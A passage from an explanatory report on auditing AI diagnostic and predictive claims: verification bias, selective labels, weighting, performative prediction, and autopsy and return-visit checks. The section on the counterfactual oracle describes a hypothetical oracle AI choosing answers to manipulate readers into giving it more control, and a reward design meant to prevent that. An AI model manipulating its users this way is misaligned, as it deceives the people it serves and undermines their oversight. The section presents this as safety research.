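Combining the two sources works even better. The hospital has to investigate complaints anyway, so it already knows that 200 of those 392 claims were wrong. It then randomly samples 500 of the other 9,608 claims and finds about 10 errors, which implies about 192 in the whole group. Adding the 200 gives about 392 errors, or 3.9%. The interval is narrower because uncertainty remains only for the claims that nobody complained about.

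| What the hospital checks | Claims checked | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 392 | 200 | 51% | 46% to 56% |
| 500 claims drawn by lot | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| All complaints, plus 500 of the rest drawn by lot | 892 | 210 | 3.9% | 2.9% to 5.5% |

The advantage disappears if the complaints use up the audit budget. A hospital that could make only 500 checks in all would have 108 left for the other claims, and its margin of error would grow from about 1.7 percentage points to 2.6.

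Choosing claims at random also doesn't solve the problem of patients whom nobody can reach. Suppose staff fail to trace 50 of the 500 patients and find 18 errors among the other 450. The error rate among the traced patients is 4%, but across all 500 it could be anything from 3.6%, if the missing claims were all correct, to 13.6%, if they were all wrong. Tracing those 50 patients may help more than adding hundreds of new ones to the sample.

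### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this distortion *verification bias*. It arises when the result of the test under study influences which patients get the definitive test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an invented cancer screening programme of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a *sensitivity* of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy patients, a *specificity* of 58%.

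The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 with normal scans. By these estimates, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers (57%) and cleared 350 of 383 healthy patients (91%). The uncorrected figures had wrongly made the scan look better at catching cancer than at clearing healthy patients.

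Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Selective checking is less likely to bias calibration than sensitivity. Medical researchers use the term "predictive value" for the share of claims made with 97% confidence that prove right. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. A hospital could check a tenth of its 97% claims and half of its 80% claims, and the error rate within each group would still be unbiased. Predictive values become biased too when other information about the patient also prompts checks, as happens when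 checks follow complaints.

The correction is also unstable when checks of the reassuring results find only a few errors. In the screening example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. They selected about 10% of the patients for checking, mostly those with high test results, and repeated the draw five times. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as one with only 100 patients, all of them checked. A good rule-out system makes few errors by design, so an audit of its claims is likely to have this problem.

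Checks can also differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an American study of lung scans for clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had angiography, the definitive test. The researchers checked whether the other 74 later showed signs of a clot. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a system look more accurate than it is, because the weaker test misses some of the system's errors. The same would happen if a hospital scanned the patients who complained and only phoned the rest.

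### When a decision determines what anyone can learn

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem in machine learning that is similar to verification bias, using bail as its main example. A judge who releases a defendant before trial later learns whether the defendant came to court. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come. Human decisions therefore determine which outcomes exist, so an auditor cannot fill in the missing ones by ordering more checks.

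Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would miss a court date. Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and only those defendants had a chance to miss court. The records can therefore be used to check the algorithm when it would jail someone a judge released, but not when it would release someone a judge jailed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same obstacle at a lending company, which had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved.

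Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Cases go to essentially whichever judge is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were therefore on record, and asked what would happen if the algorithm jailed the riskiest of them first. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. They could have achieved the same reduction by following the algorithm's ranking and jailing only 6.3 points more. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this approach *contraction*.

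To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm would cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people. But judges also see things that aren't in the record, such as a defendant's demeanour. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about these unrecorded factors, which makes the estimate more credible but doesn't prove it.

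A hospital could use this method if some of its doctors order scans more readily than others after the system has ruled out a clot. If the shift schedule decides which doctor a patient sees, the scans that cautious doctors order show what their colleagues are probably missing. The system's claims would still go unchecked when even the most cautious doctor accepts them.

### Weighting the claims that were checked

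*Inverse-probability weighting* extends the arithmetic of Begg and Greenes to any pattern of checking. Each checked claim counts as 1/*π* claims, where *π* is the probability that someone would check it. In the combined audit above, every complaint has a *π* of 1 and counts once, while each of the 500 claims drawn at random counts as 9,608/500, or about 19.2. The weighted error total is 200 + 10 × 19.2 = 392, as before.

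This works because the hospital chose the probabilities. When checks depend on what patients and doctors do, the auditor has to estimate *π* from recorded facts such as age, ward and stated confidence, and must assume that nothing else affected who got a check. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. It fails in the complaints example, because patients with a missed clot feel ill and come back. The correct weights there, 2 for a wrong claim and 50 for a right one, would recover the true rate of 4%, but no recorded fact distinguishes the two groups before the check. An auditor who knows only that the hospital checked 3.92% of its claims would give every checked claim a weight of 25.5 and get 51% again.

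Weighting also requires every claim to have some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely realistic when people decide who gets checked, because the cases that look clearest to them never enter the data. Confident claims are especially likely to have no chance of a check. If every doctor sends home every patient whom the system clears at 99.9%, weighting cannot make up for the missing checks. A tiny chance is hardly better, because one checked claim with a *π* of 0.001 counts as a thousand claims and can dominate the result.

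Recent work has not removed these limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming both that outcomes are missing at random and that every case has a real chance of being observed. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes every method of filling in the missing outcomes as dependent on assumptions nobody can verify. Without such assumptions, an auditor can only give a range. For the hospital that checked 392 complaints and found 200 errors, the true error rate could be as low as 2% if all the unchecked claims were right, or as high as 98% if they were all wrong. An auditor would learn more from checking a few hundred claims at random than from any amount of reweighting.

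### Stretching a small audit with a second model

Investigating claims by hand is expensive, but another AI model could read all 10,000 records, including what happened to the patients afterwards, and flag the claims that look wrong. Suppose it flags 500 claims, or 5%, catching 360 of the 400 errors and wrongly flagging 140 sound claims. The hospital can correct the 5% figure using its random audit. The 500 audited claims contain about 20 errors and 25 flags, so the flags overstate the error rate by one percentage point. Subtracting this from 5% gives 4%.

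This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In general form:

estimate = *λ* × (share of unaudited claims with a flag) + average over audited claims of (*Z* − *λ* × *g*)

*Z* is 1 if the investigators found the claim wrong, *g* is 1 if the second model flagged it, and *λ* sets how much the flags count. When *λ* is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary audit. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any *λ* fixed in advance, even if the flags are biased.

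The second model makes the result more precise if it is accurate enough. In the example, the margin of error falls from about 1.7 percentage points to 1.25 with *λ* at 1, as if the hospital had audited about 940 claims. A weaker model that caught only 300 of the errors and wrongly flagged 500 sound claims would increase the margin to about 2.2 points at the same *λ*, because its flags would add more noise than information. Lowering *λ* to about 0.35 would reduce the margin to 1.5 points. A reviewer based on the same model as the system under audit may miss the errors that system makes, in which case its flags would add little.

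The method still depends on a random sample. If the hospital put its 392 complaint checks into the formula instead, it would get nearly 8%, about twice the true rate.

### Claims that change the outcome

Even if the hospital checked every claim, acting on a claim could change whether it came true. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a prediction that can change what it is about, making itself true or false. This affects predictions more than diagnoses. Telling a doctor that a patient will get worse can change what happens next. A claim that the patient has no clot can't remove an existing clot, although it may stop anyone from finding it.

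*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people often predict an illness in order to prevent it. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of deteriorating within two days, and 90 of them would indeed deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent two-thirds of these cases, so only 30 patients deteriorate. An auditor then concludes that claims made at 90% come true 30% of the time. If the hospital told its doctors to read 90% as 30%, they would treat fewer patients, and more would deteriorate.

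The opposite error is harder to notice, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who should be offered ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts recipients of stem-cell transplants in that group, more of them may die because they no longer get ECMO, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction. The hospital also wouldn't find out if ECMO improved enough to save such patients.

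A prognosis can make it harder to learn from an outcome even when it doesn't change whether the patient survives. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who would have died anyway may die sooner because doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis. The prognosis was right, but the death isn't evidence for it, since a patient who could have recovered would also have died without life support.

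*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking at patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. These cases are informative but not representative, because doctors or families may have seen a reason for hope that the model did not take into account. Using them to correct for self-fulfilling predictions can therefore reintroduce the problem of checking only selected cases.

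### Accurate models that harm patients

A prediction model can score better after release because decisions based on it harm people in the way it predicted. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and offers radiotherapy only to patients with good prospects. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have worse prospects but benefit most from radiotherapy because their tumours respond better to it.

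An invented example shows the effect on the scores. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive six months. Once the centre follows the model, survival in the first group drops to 20, while survival in the second stays at 70. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Twenty more patients have died, but a monitoring team that watched only AUROC would report an improvement.

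Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the reverse can also happen. If doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model's AUROC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration gives a different signal. In the invented example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived, so its probabilities no longer match the results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors base treatment on it, then it either changed no treatments or changed them only where the change made no difference to outcomes. Perfect calibration before and after release is therefore a sign that a model meant to improve treatment has not done so.

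Loss of calibration alone does not show whether the model helped or harmed patients. In the example, survival was lower than predicted, which suggests harm, whereas fewer patients deteriorating than predicted would suggest benefit. Both interpretations assume that nothing else changed. The loss of calibration also disappears if the developer retrains the model on the new records. The model then learns that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so its predictions match the outcomes under the harmful policy.

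These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient records. The proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that a harmful model's scores can rise even without extreme treatment effects, but they don't estimate how many models in use are like this.

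The difficulty is much older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, however strongly they influence events. But such forecasts may be worthless. Suppose every depositor at a bank trusts the same forecaster. If it announces a 0% chance of a run, everyone stays calm and there is no run. If it announces 100%, everyone rushes to withdraw, and if it announces 50%, a run happens half the time. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 50% forecast leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. The 0% and 100% forecasts both earn a perfect Brier score, even though the second causes a run that ruins the bank.

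Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that a forecaster who can influence outcomes can improve its score either by predicting better or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

### Making claims that nobody sees

The most direct remedy is to keep some claims secret. For a randomly chosen 5% of patients, the software stores the claim record with the system's prediction, but nobody at the hospital sees it until the outcome is known. Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the system. Out of 10,000 claims, this yields 500 whose outcomes the system could not have influenced. The hospital still has to follow up all 500 patients, because keeping claims secret doesn't prevent selective checking.

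Secret claims show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether doctors who see them make better decisions. Testing that requires a comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomly assigns some caregivers to use the system and others to work without it, then compares their patients' outcomes. Randomising whole wards or practices also keeps doctors from applying what they learned from the system's advice to patients in the comparison group. The study must be much larger than one that randomises individual patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

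Comparing outcomes before and after the system's arrival is cheaper, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

When a recommendation can't be judged on its own, a related method is to compare it with a random alternative. If an AI system picks the research project most likely to succeed, a funder can support both that project and another drawn at random from the list, then compare the results. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, 2017) suggests this method and also describes how to use secret predictions to train AI systems.

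### The counterfactual oracle

An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable one might choose its answers for their effect on readers, for instance to persuade them to give it more control. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads:

1. A user asks about a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
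2. With a small probability, an *erasure event* *E* occurs. The answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automated system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*).
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not. The oracle gets the most reward by stating the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads its answer. Influencing readers gains it nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward and showing that events in the world where people read the answer cannot.

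Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions partly came true because people read them, as the actual profit was then 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was going to earn 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on predictions that people read did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its predictions. A network scored on predictions that people read could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5 for the same company, which would then earn exactly 10.5, or 75% more than it would have earned otherwise.

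For warnings, the counterfactual answer is usually the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they intend to prevent whatever the oracle predicts. It also proposes a version that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so that no user loses a real answer. The answers then depend on how accurate that model is.

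The original design has several limitations. The automated scorer must determine the truth without help, which rules out vague questions. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone still gives the treatment and records the result after the answer is erased. Users also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second answer. Only erased answers are scored, so erasing 1% of 10,000 answers provides only 100 scores.

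### The objection to withholding advice

All these designs withhold advice that might have helped some people. If a system is 95% sure that a patient will stop breathing tonight, and the hospital hides the warning so that treatment won't distort its accuracy statistics, the patient may die. Doctors have a duty to their current patients, and better figures for future patients don't obviously override it.

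The usual reply is that the hospital does not yet know whether the advice helps. The radiotherapy example shows that accurate predictions can make care worse, so the patients who get the advice may be the ones at risk. Patients without it still receive ordinary care. D'Amour discusses a trial design by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomises only whether a human expert sees the AI's recommendation. The expert makes the decision in both groups, and the trial can still measure whether the recommendation improves decisions.

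This reply is strong for a new system and weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. A hospital can respond by withholding advice from only a small share of patients and stopping as soon as the results are clear. To do this, it can use statistical tests that stay valid no matter how often it checks the results. If it can't install the system everywhere at once, it can choose the first wards at random, so that no one loses advice they would otherwise have had.

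The hospital may reasonably decide never to withhold urgent warnings, but it then loses its cleanest evidence about some of the claims that matter most. For rule-outs, it can instead give every doctor the advice and offer an extra scan to a few randomly chosen patients among those cleared. The scan exposes people who are probably healthy to radiation and expense, so it needs their consent, and some will refuse. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the scanned patients are no longer a random sample of those cleared.

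## Medicine: autopsies and later diagnoses

An autopsy, a later scan or biopsy, or a patient's return in worse health can show whether a diagnosis was right. Autopsies have the longest history. In the eighteenth century, the anatomist Giovanni Morgagni described 640 of them, comparing each patient's symptoms with the condition of the organs. Researchers now use autopsies to count how often doctors miss a disease.

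### How an autopsy tests a diagnosis

*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden pain in his upper abdomen. Doctors had blamed similar pain on a kidney stone the year before. His blood tests were normal, a painkiller helped, and the doctor sent him home with the same diagnosis. His mother found him dead the next morning. The autopsy showed a perforated stomach ulcer and widespread inflammation of the abdominal lining.

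To turn such cases into an error rate, reviewers compare the diagnosis made before death, taken from the chart or the autopsy request form, with the diseases and cause of death that the pathologist found. They then sort any disagreement into classes. The usual scheme is named after Lee Goldman, an American doctor who used it in a 1983 study. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) defines the classes as follows.

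| Class | What the autopsy shows |
|---|---|
| I | Doctors missed a major diagnosis, and knowing it would probably have changed treatment and led to longer survival or a cure |
| II | Doctors missed a major diagnosis, but knowing it would not have changed treatment or survival |
| III | Doctors missed a minor diagnosis related to the fatal disease but not a direct cause of death |
| IV | Doctors missed a minor diagnosis unrelated to the cause of death |
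| V | The autopsy agrees with the diagnosis in life |

Classes I and II together are called *major errors*. The man with the ulcer belongs in Class I if the reviewers think surgery could have saved him. Reviewers often disagree on such hypothetical questions. According to *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), their agreement is likely to be "fair to moderate at best".

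A missed diagnosis isn't always a doctor's mistake. *Are Autopsy Findings Still Relevant to the Management of Critically Ill Patients* found that in more than half of the discrepancies, doctors could not have made the diagnosis in the time they had, despite ordering the right tests. Whether the diagnosis was possible matters when judging a doctor, but not when checking calibration. If an AI system is 97% confident in cases that nobody could have diagnosed with that much certainty, it is overconfident.

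The classes also cover only diagnoses that doctors missed, not diagnoses of diseases the patient never had or correct diagnoses made too late. An AI system that listed a dozen possible diseases for every patient would therefore do well on this measure.

### How often autopsies find a missed diagnosis

In 2003, Shojania and colleagues published a systematic review of 53 autopsy series in *JAMA*. The median rate of major errors was 23.5%, ranging from 4.1% to 49.8%, and the median rate of Class I errors was 9.0%. After adjustment for the kinds of patients, the country and the share of deaths with an autopsy, major errors fell by about 19% per decade and Class I errors by about 33%. But *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015) cites a study of 1,800 randomly selected autopsies in Berlin, where the Class I rate was still 10.7% in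 2008.

Doctors have usually explained such high error rates by saying that they request autopsies for the patients who puzzled them. The 2003 review tested this explanation by using the share of deaths autopsied as a measure of selection. A hospital that autopsies only 5% of its dead could be choosing the most puzzling cases, but the more it autopsies, the less it can select. If selection accounted for the errors, autopsies should find very few of them at hospitals that examine most of their dead.

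The review's statistical model estimated that a US hospital of the time would find major errors in 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of deaths, roughly the national average, and in 8.4% if it examined them all. Selection can therefore almost triple the major error rate, so an audit needs to correct for it. But selection doesn't explain all the errors, since about one death in 12 would still reveal one if every death were examined. Selection has less effect on Class I errors, for which the estimate fell from 6.7% to 4.1% between the same two autopsy rates. The figures for examining every death are extrapolations.

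A comparison of three intensive care units doesn't depend on the model. Shojania, Burton and colleagues, in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, cite a British unit that autopsied 8% of its dead and found important missed diagnoses in 39% of those autopsies. A French unit autopsied 53% and found them in 32%, and a Belgian unit autopsied 93% and found them in 26%. If the British doctors had chosen to autopsy every patient with an important missed diagnosis, such errors would have affected only about 3% of all deaths in their unit (39% of 8%), while the Belgian autopsies found them in about 24% of all deaths. The units treated different patients, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. In several other studies, doctors could predict little or not at all which autopsies would reveal something important.

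Verification bias also affects autopsy studies, because errors among patients who never have an autopsy stay hidden. Shojania and colleagues estimated how many cases of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, doctors had missed in this way:

1. Doctors had found 77 cases in life, and autopsies revealed six more. On these figures alone, doctors caught 77 of 83, or 93%.
2. Only 14% of the hospital's deaths led to an autopsy. If missed cases were equally common among the other deaths, there would be 6/0.14, or about 43, in all.
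3. That is too many, because doctors do select to some extent. The model predicted major errors in 26% of autopsies at a 14% autopsy rate and in 10% at a 100% rate. Multiplying 43 by 10/26 leaves about 16 missed cases.
4. Doctors therefore caught about 77 of 93 cases, or roughly 82%.

The same correction lowered the estimated share of pulmonary embolisms that doctors caught from 97% to 91%, and the share of active tuberculosis cases from 96% to 83%. For tuberculosis, the plausible range was 42% to 91%, because the estimate depends heavily on the autopsy rate, which was uncertain. Shojania and colleagues conclude that autopsy rates below 10% are too low to assess diagnosis reliably.

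### When doctors feel certain

Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, tested whether doctors' certainty predicted what an autopsy would find. Of 270 patients who died in one intensive care unit in 1998 and 1999, 126 had an autopsy. The researchers sorted the diagnoses by certainty and looked for fatal diagnostic errors where treatment might have prevented the death. They found such errors in 8.7% of patients when doctors were completely certain, 10.0% when they were slightly less certain, and 10.5% when their certainty was low.

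The study found only 12 such errors in all, too few to conclude that certainty is worthless. If the three groups had been equal in size, each would have had 42 patients and about four errors, and the 95% interval for each error rate would have run from about 3% to 23%. Errors could have been several times as common among the uncertain diagnoses without the study detecting it. Researchers would need roughly 230 autopsies in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, from 8.7% to 17.4%.

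Selection further complicates the comparison. Among the patients who had an autopsy, 15 had no chronic disease and a low-certainty diagnosis, compared with only one of the 144 patients who had no autopsy. The study also recorded certainty in three levels instead of as probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate calibration. It does show that treatable fatal errors occur even when doctors are certain.

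### Fewer autopsies, from less typical patients

Autopsies have become rare. Hoyert (2023), in *Autopsies in the United States in 2020*, reports that the share of US deaths with an autopsy fell from 19.1% in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020, and was only 3.1% for hospital inpatients. At Japanese hospitals, the rate fell from about 50% in 1967 to 1.8% in 2023, according to Uozaki, Kikuchi and Watanabe (2025) in *Trends in Pathological Autopsy in Japan From 1958 to 2023*. *The evolution of postmortem investigation* puts the UK hospital rate below 1%. *High prevalence of subclinical thyroid nodular disease in autopsies from Mexico* reports that the rate at a Mexico City teaching hospital fell from 19% in 1992 to 2% in 2019, and to 0.5% in 2021 and 2022.

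Autopsies have declined partly because, in 1971, the body that accredits US hospitals stopped requiring them to autopsy 20% to 25% of patients who died. Cost, reluctance to ask grieving families, and confidence in modern scans have also contributed. The decline reinforces itself, because doctors who never see autopsy results don't learn what they missed and have less reason to request another autopsy.

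Families' refusals may contribute less to low autopsy rates than hospitals assume. *Closing the gap* (Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,229 deaths at a teaching hospital in El Paso, Texas, where the autopsy rate fell from 3.9% in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025. Between those years, the number of consent forms rose from 27 to 48, while the number of autopsies fell from 14 to four. Many of the later forms lacked a signature or the patient's details, or gave the wrong reason for an autopsy. At four autopsies a year, the hospital would need 25 years to perform 100.

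The remaining autopsies come from an unusual group of people. In the US in 2020, 62.6% of people who died aged 15 to 24 had an autopsy, compared with 0.6% of those aged 85 and over. The rate was 98.7% for homicides and 0.8% for cancer deaths. Injuries and other external causes accounted for 60% of autopsies but less than a tenth of deaths. In Japan, the average age at autopsy is about 11 years below life expectancy for men and 16 years below for women.

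Even an autopsy after every death would not give the error rate for all patients. A wrong diagnosis makes death more likely, so checking only the dead inflates the error rate, just as checking only complaints does. Suppose a system diagnoses 99% of patients correctly, and 10% of misdiagnosed patients die, compared with 1% of the others. Autopsies would then find errors in about 9% of the deaths. To correct for this, an auditor also needs to know what happened to the survivors. AHRQ found only one autopsy study with any data on the diagnoses of patients who left hospital alive.

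The recent series by Khaba and colleagues shows that the choice of cases affects the error rate. They searched 267 autopsies at a South African hospital from 2013 to 2018 and found 51 major errors, a rate of 19.1%. The 267 include autopsies with records too incomplete to use, so the rate among usable cases must have been higher. Of the 51 errors, 45 were in Class I, and 20 of those were lung conditions, most often pneumonia. Six patients were diagnosed with pulmonary embolism but had something else, including two with a ruptured uterus, and autopsies found clots in five patients whose charts gave another explanation.

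Disagreement rates can be far higher in other groups. *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV* found that clinical and autopsy diagnoses disagreed in 63.3% of cases at a referral hospital in the Brazilian Amazon. The paper cautions against applying that figure to other patients, even at the same hospital.

### AI diagnoses checked against autopsies and expert panels

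*Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model* (Ishida, Gonoi and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of a language model against autopsies. The researchers used the files of 150 adults who had died in a Tokyo hospital between 2009 and 2013. They removed the doctors' own diagnoses of the cause of death and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model long since overtaken by newer ones, each patient's medical history, a radiologist's description of a CT scan taken after death, or both. The model listed up to three possible causes of death in order of likelihood.

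Given both the history and the scan, the model's first choice for the underlying cause of death, the disease that began the decline, was right in 78.0% of cases, compared with 69.3% given the history alone and 42.0% given the scan alone. It did worse on the immediate cause, such as respiratory failure, at 61.3% with both sources. The model gave no probabilities, so the study measures accuracy but not calibration.

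Ishida and colleagues left out 54 of the original 204 adults because the autopsy had not established one or both causes of death. If those cases had been included, the model's accuracy on underlying causes could have been anywhere from 57% to 84%. The pathologists had also read the patients' histories, so a misleading history could have led them and the model to the same wrong answer.

According to AHRQ, 1% to 5% of autopsies leave the main cause of death uncertain, though the share reaches 40% for some kinds, such as autopsies on newborns. Pathologists also make mistakes. If autopsies were wrong at random in 3% of cases, a system that was right 97% of the time would appear to be right only about 94% of the time, and to make about twice as many errors as it did.

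Newer studies compare models with other kinds of ground truth. *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the records, including scans and laboratory results, of 539 patients at a South African hospital. Expert panels decided the correct diagnoses for 300 of the cases, and three language models, calibrated against the panels, did the scoring. Every model scored higher on average than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses and beat them in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model.

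An expert panel can correct a hurried ward doctor, but unlike a pathologist it has little evidence beyond the patient's file. Senior clinicians re-examined the cases on which the models and the panel disagreed most. On those cases, a combination of three models probably did better than the panel originally had. The panel's answers were therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the models' apparent errors may have been the panel's.

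*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* examines a prediction that can be checked within days or weeks. After an artery in the brain bursts, some patients lose blood flow to part of the brain. A ChatGPT model predicted which patients this would happen to about as well as two intensive care specialists. However, when the researchers reduced the model's probabilities to the four risk categories the specialists had used, its early predictions no longer met the study's standard for matching the specialists. The model's confidence score did not reliably indicate its accuracy.

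Tests on old files like those from Tokyo and South Africa show what a model can do with records that researchers have selected and prepared, but nobody uses the answers to treat patients. An audit of a system in use would follow its claim records to their outcomes, which would be very slow if it relied on autopsies alone. A hospital with 700 deaths a year and the US inpatient autopsy rate of 3.1% would perform about 22 autopsies annually. Under the rule of three, it would need nearly 14 years without an error to show that the error rate was below 1%, and even then only among patients who died. Researchers have followed AI in live use to later outcomes in breast screening, where errors can be found while patients are alive, but they did so in a trial rather than a routine audit.

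### Return visits after a missed stroke

Hospitals can find some missed diagnoses in their ordinary records. In 2018 the neurologists Ava Liberman and David Newman-Toker described a method called SPADE, short for Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error. It pairs a symptom with a dangerous disease that doctors can mistake for something harmless. Dizziness and stroke are a typical pair, because a stroke at the back of the brain can resemble an inner-ear problem.

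Suppose a group of hospitals sends home 10,000 dizzy patients with a diagnosis of inner-ear trouble, and 40 of them return with a stroke within 30 days. Some of those strokes would be unrelated to the first visit. To estimate how many, an analyst can count strokes among the same patients several months later, when any link to that visit should have faded. If the later rate is five per 30 days, the first month had 35 more strokes than expected, which suggests that about 0.35% of the inner-ear diagnoses were wrong. Timing provides another check, because returns from missed strokes should cluster in the first days and then decline, while unrelated strokes should occur at a steady rate.

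SPADE can also work backwards from the disease. If the hospitals admitted 1,000 stroke patients in the same period, 4% of them were the 40 who had recently gone home with a harmless diagnosis. Checking calibration requires the forward count, because it starts from the diagnoses. If an AI system had made all 10,000 reassuring diagnoses at 99.9% confidence, it should have made about ten errors, not 35.

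The method can't identify which 35 of the 40 patients had a missed diagnosis, so it can test a system's error rate but not whether any single claim was right. It also misses patients who go to a hospital outside the group, die at home, or recover without returning. Some of the extra strokes may have happened only after the first visit, with the dizziness being a treatable early warning. Reviewers would have to decide beforehand whether to count such cases as errors.

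### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening programmes can make a similar check by counting *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. A rise in interval cancers after a programme adopts AI would suggest that the new way of reading scans misses more cancers.

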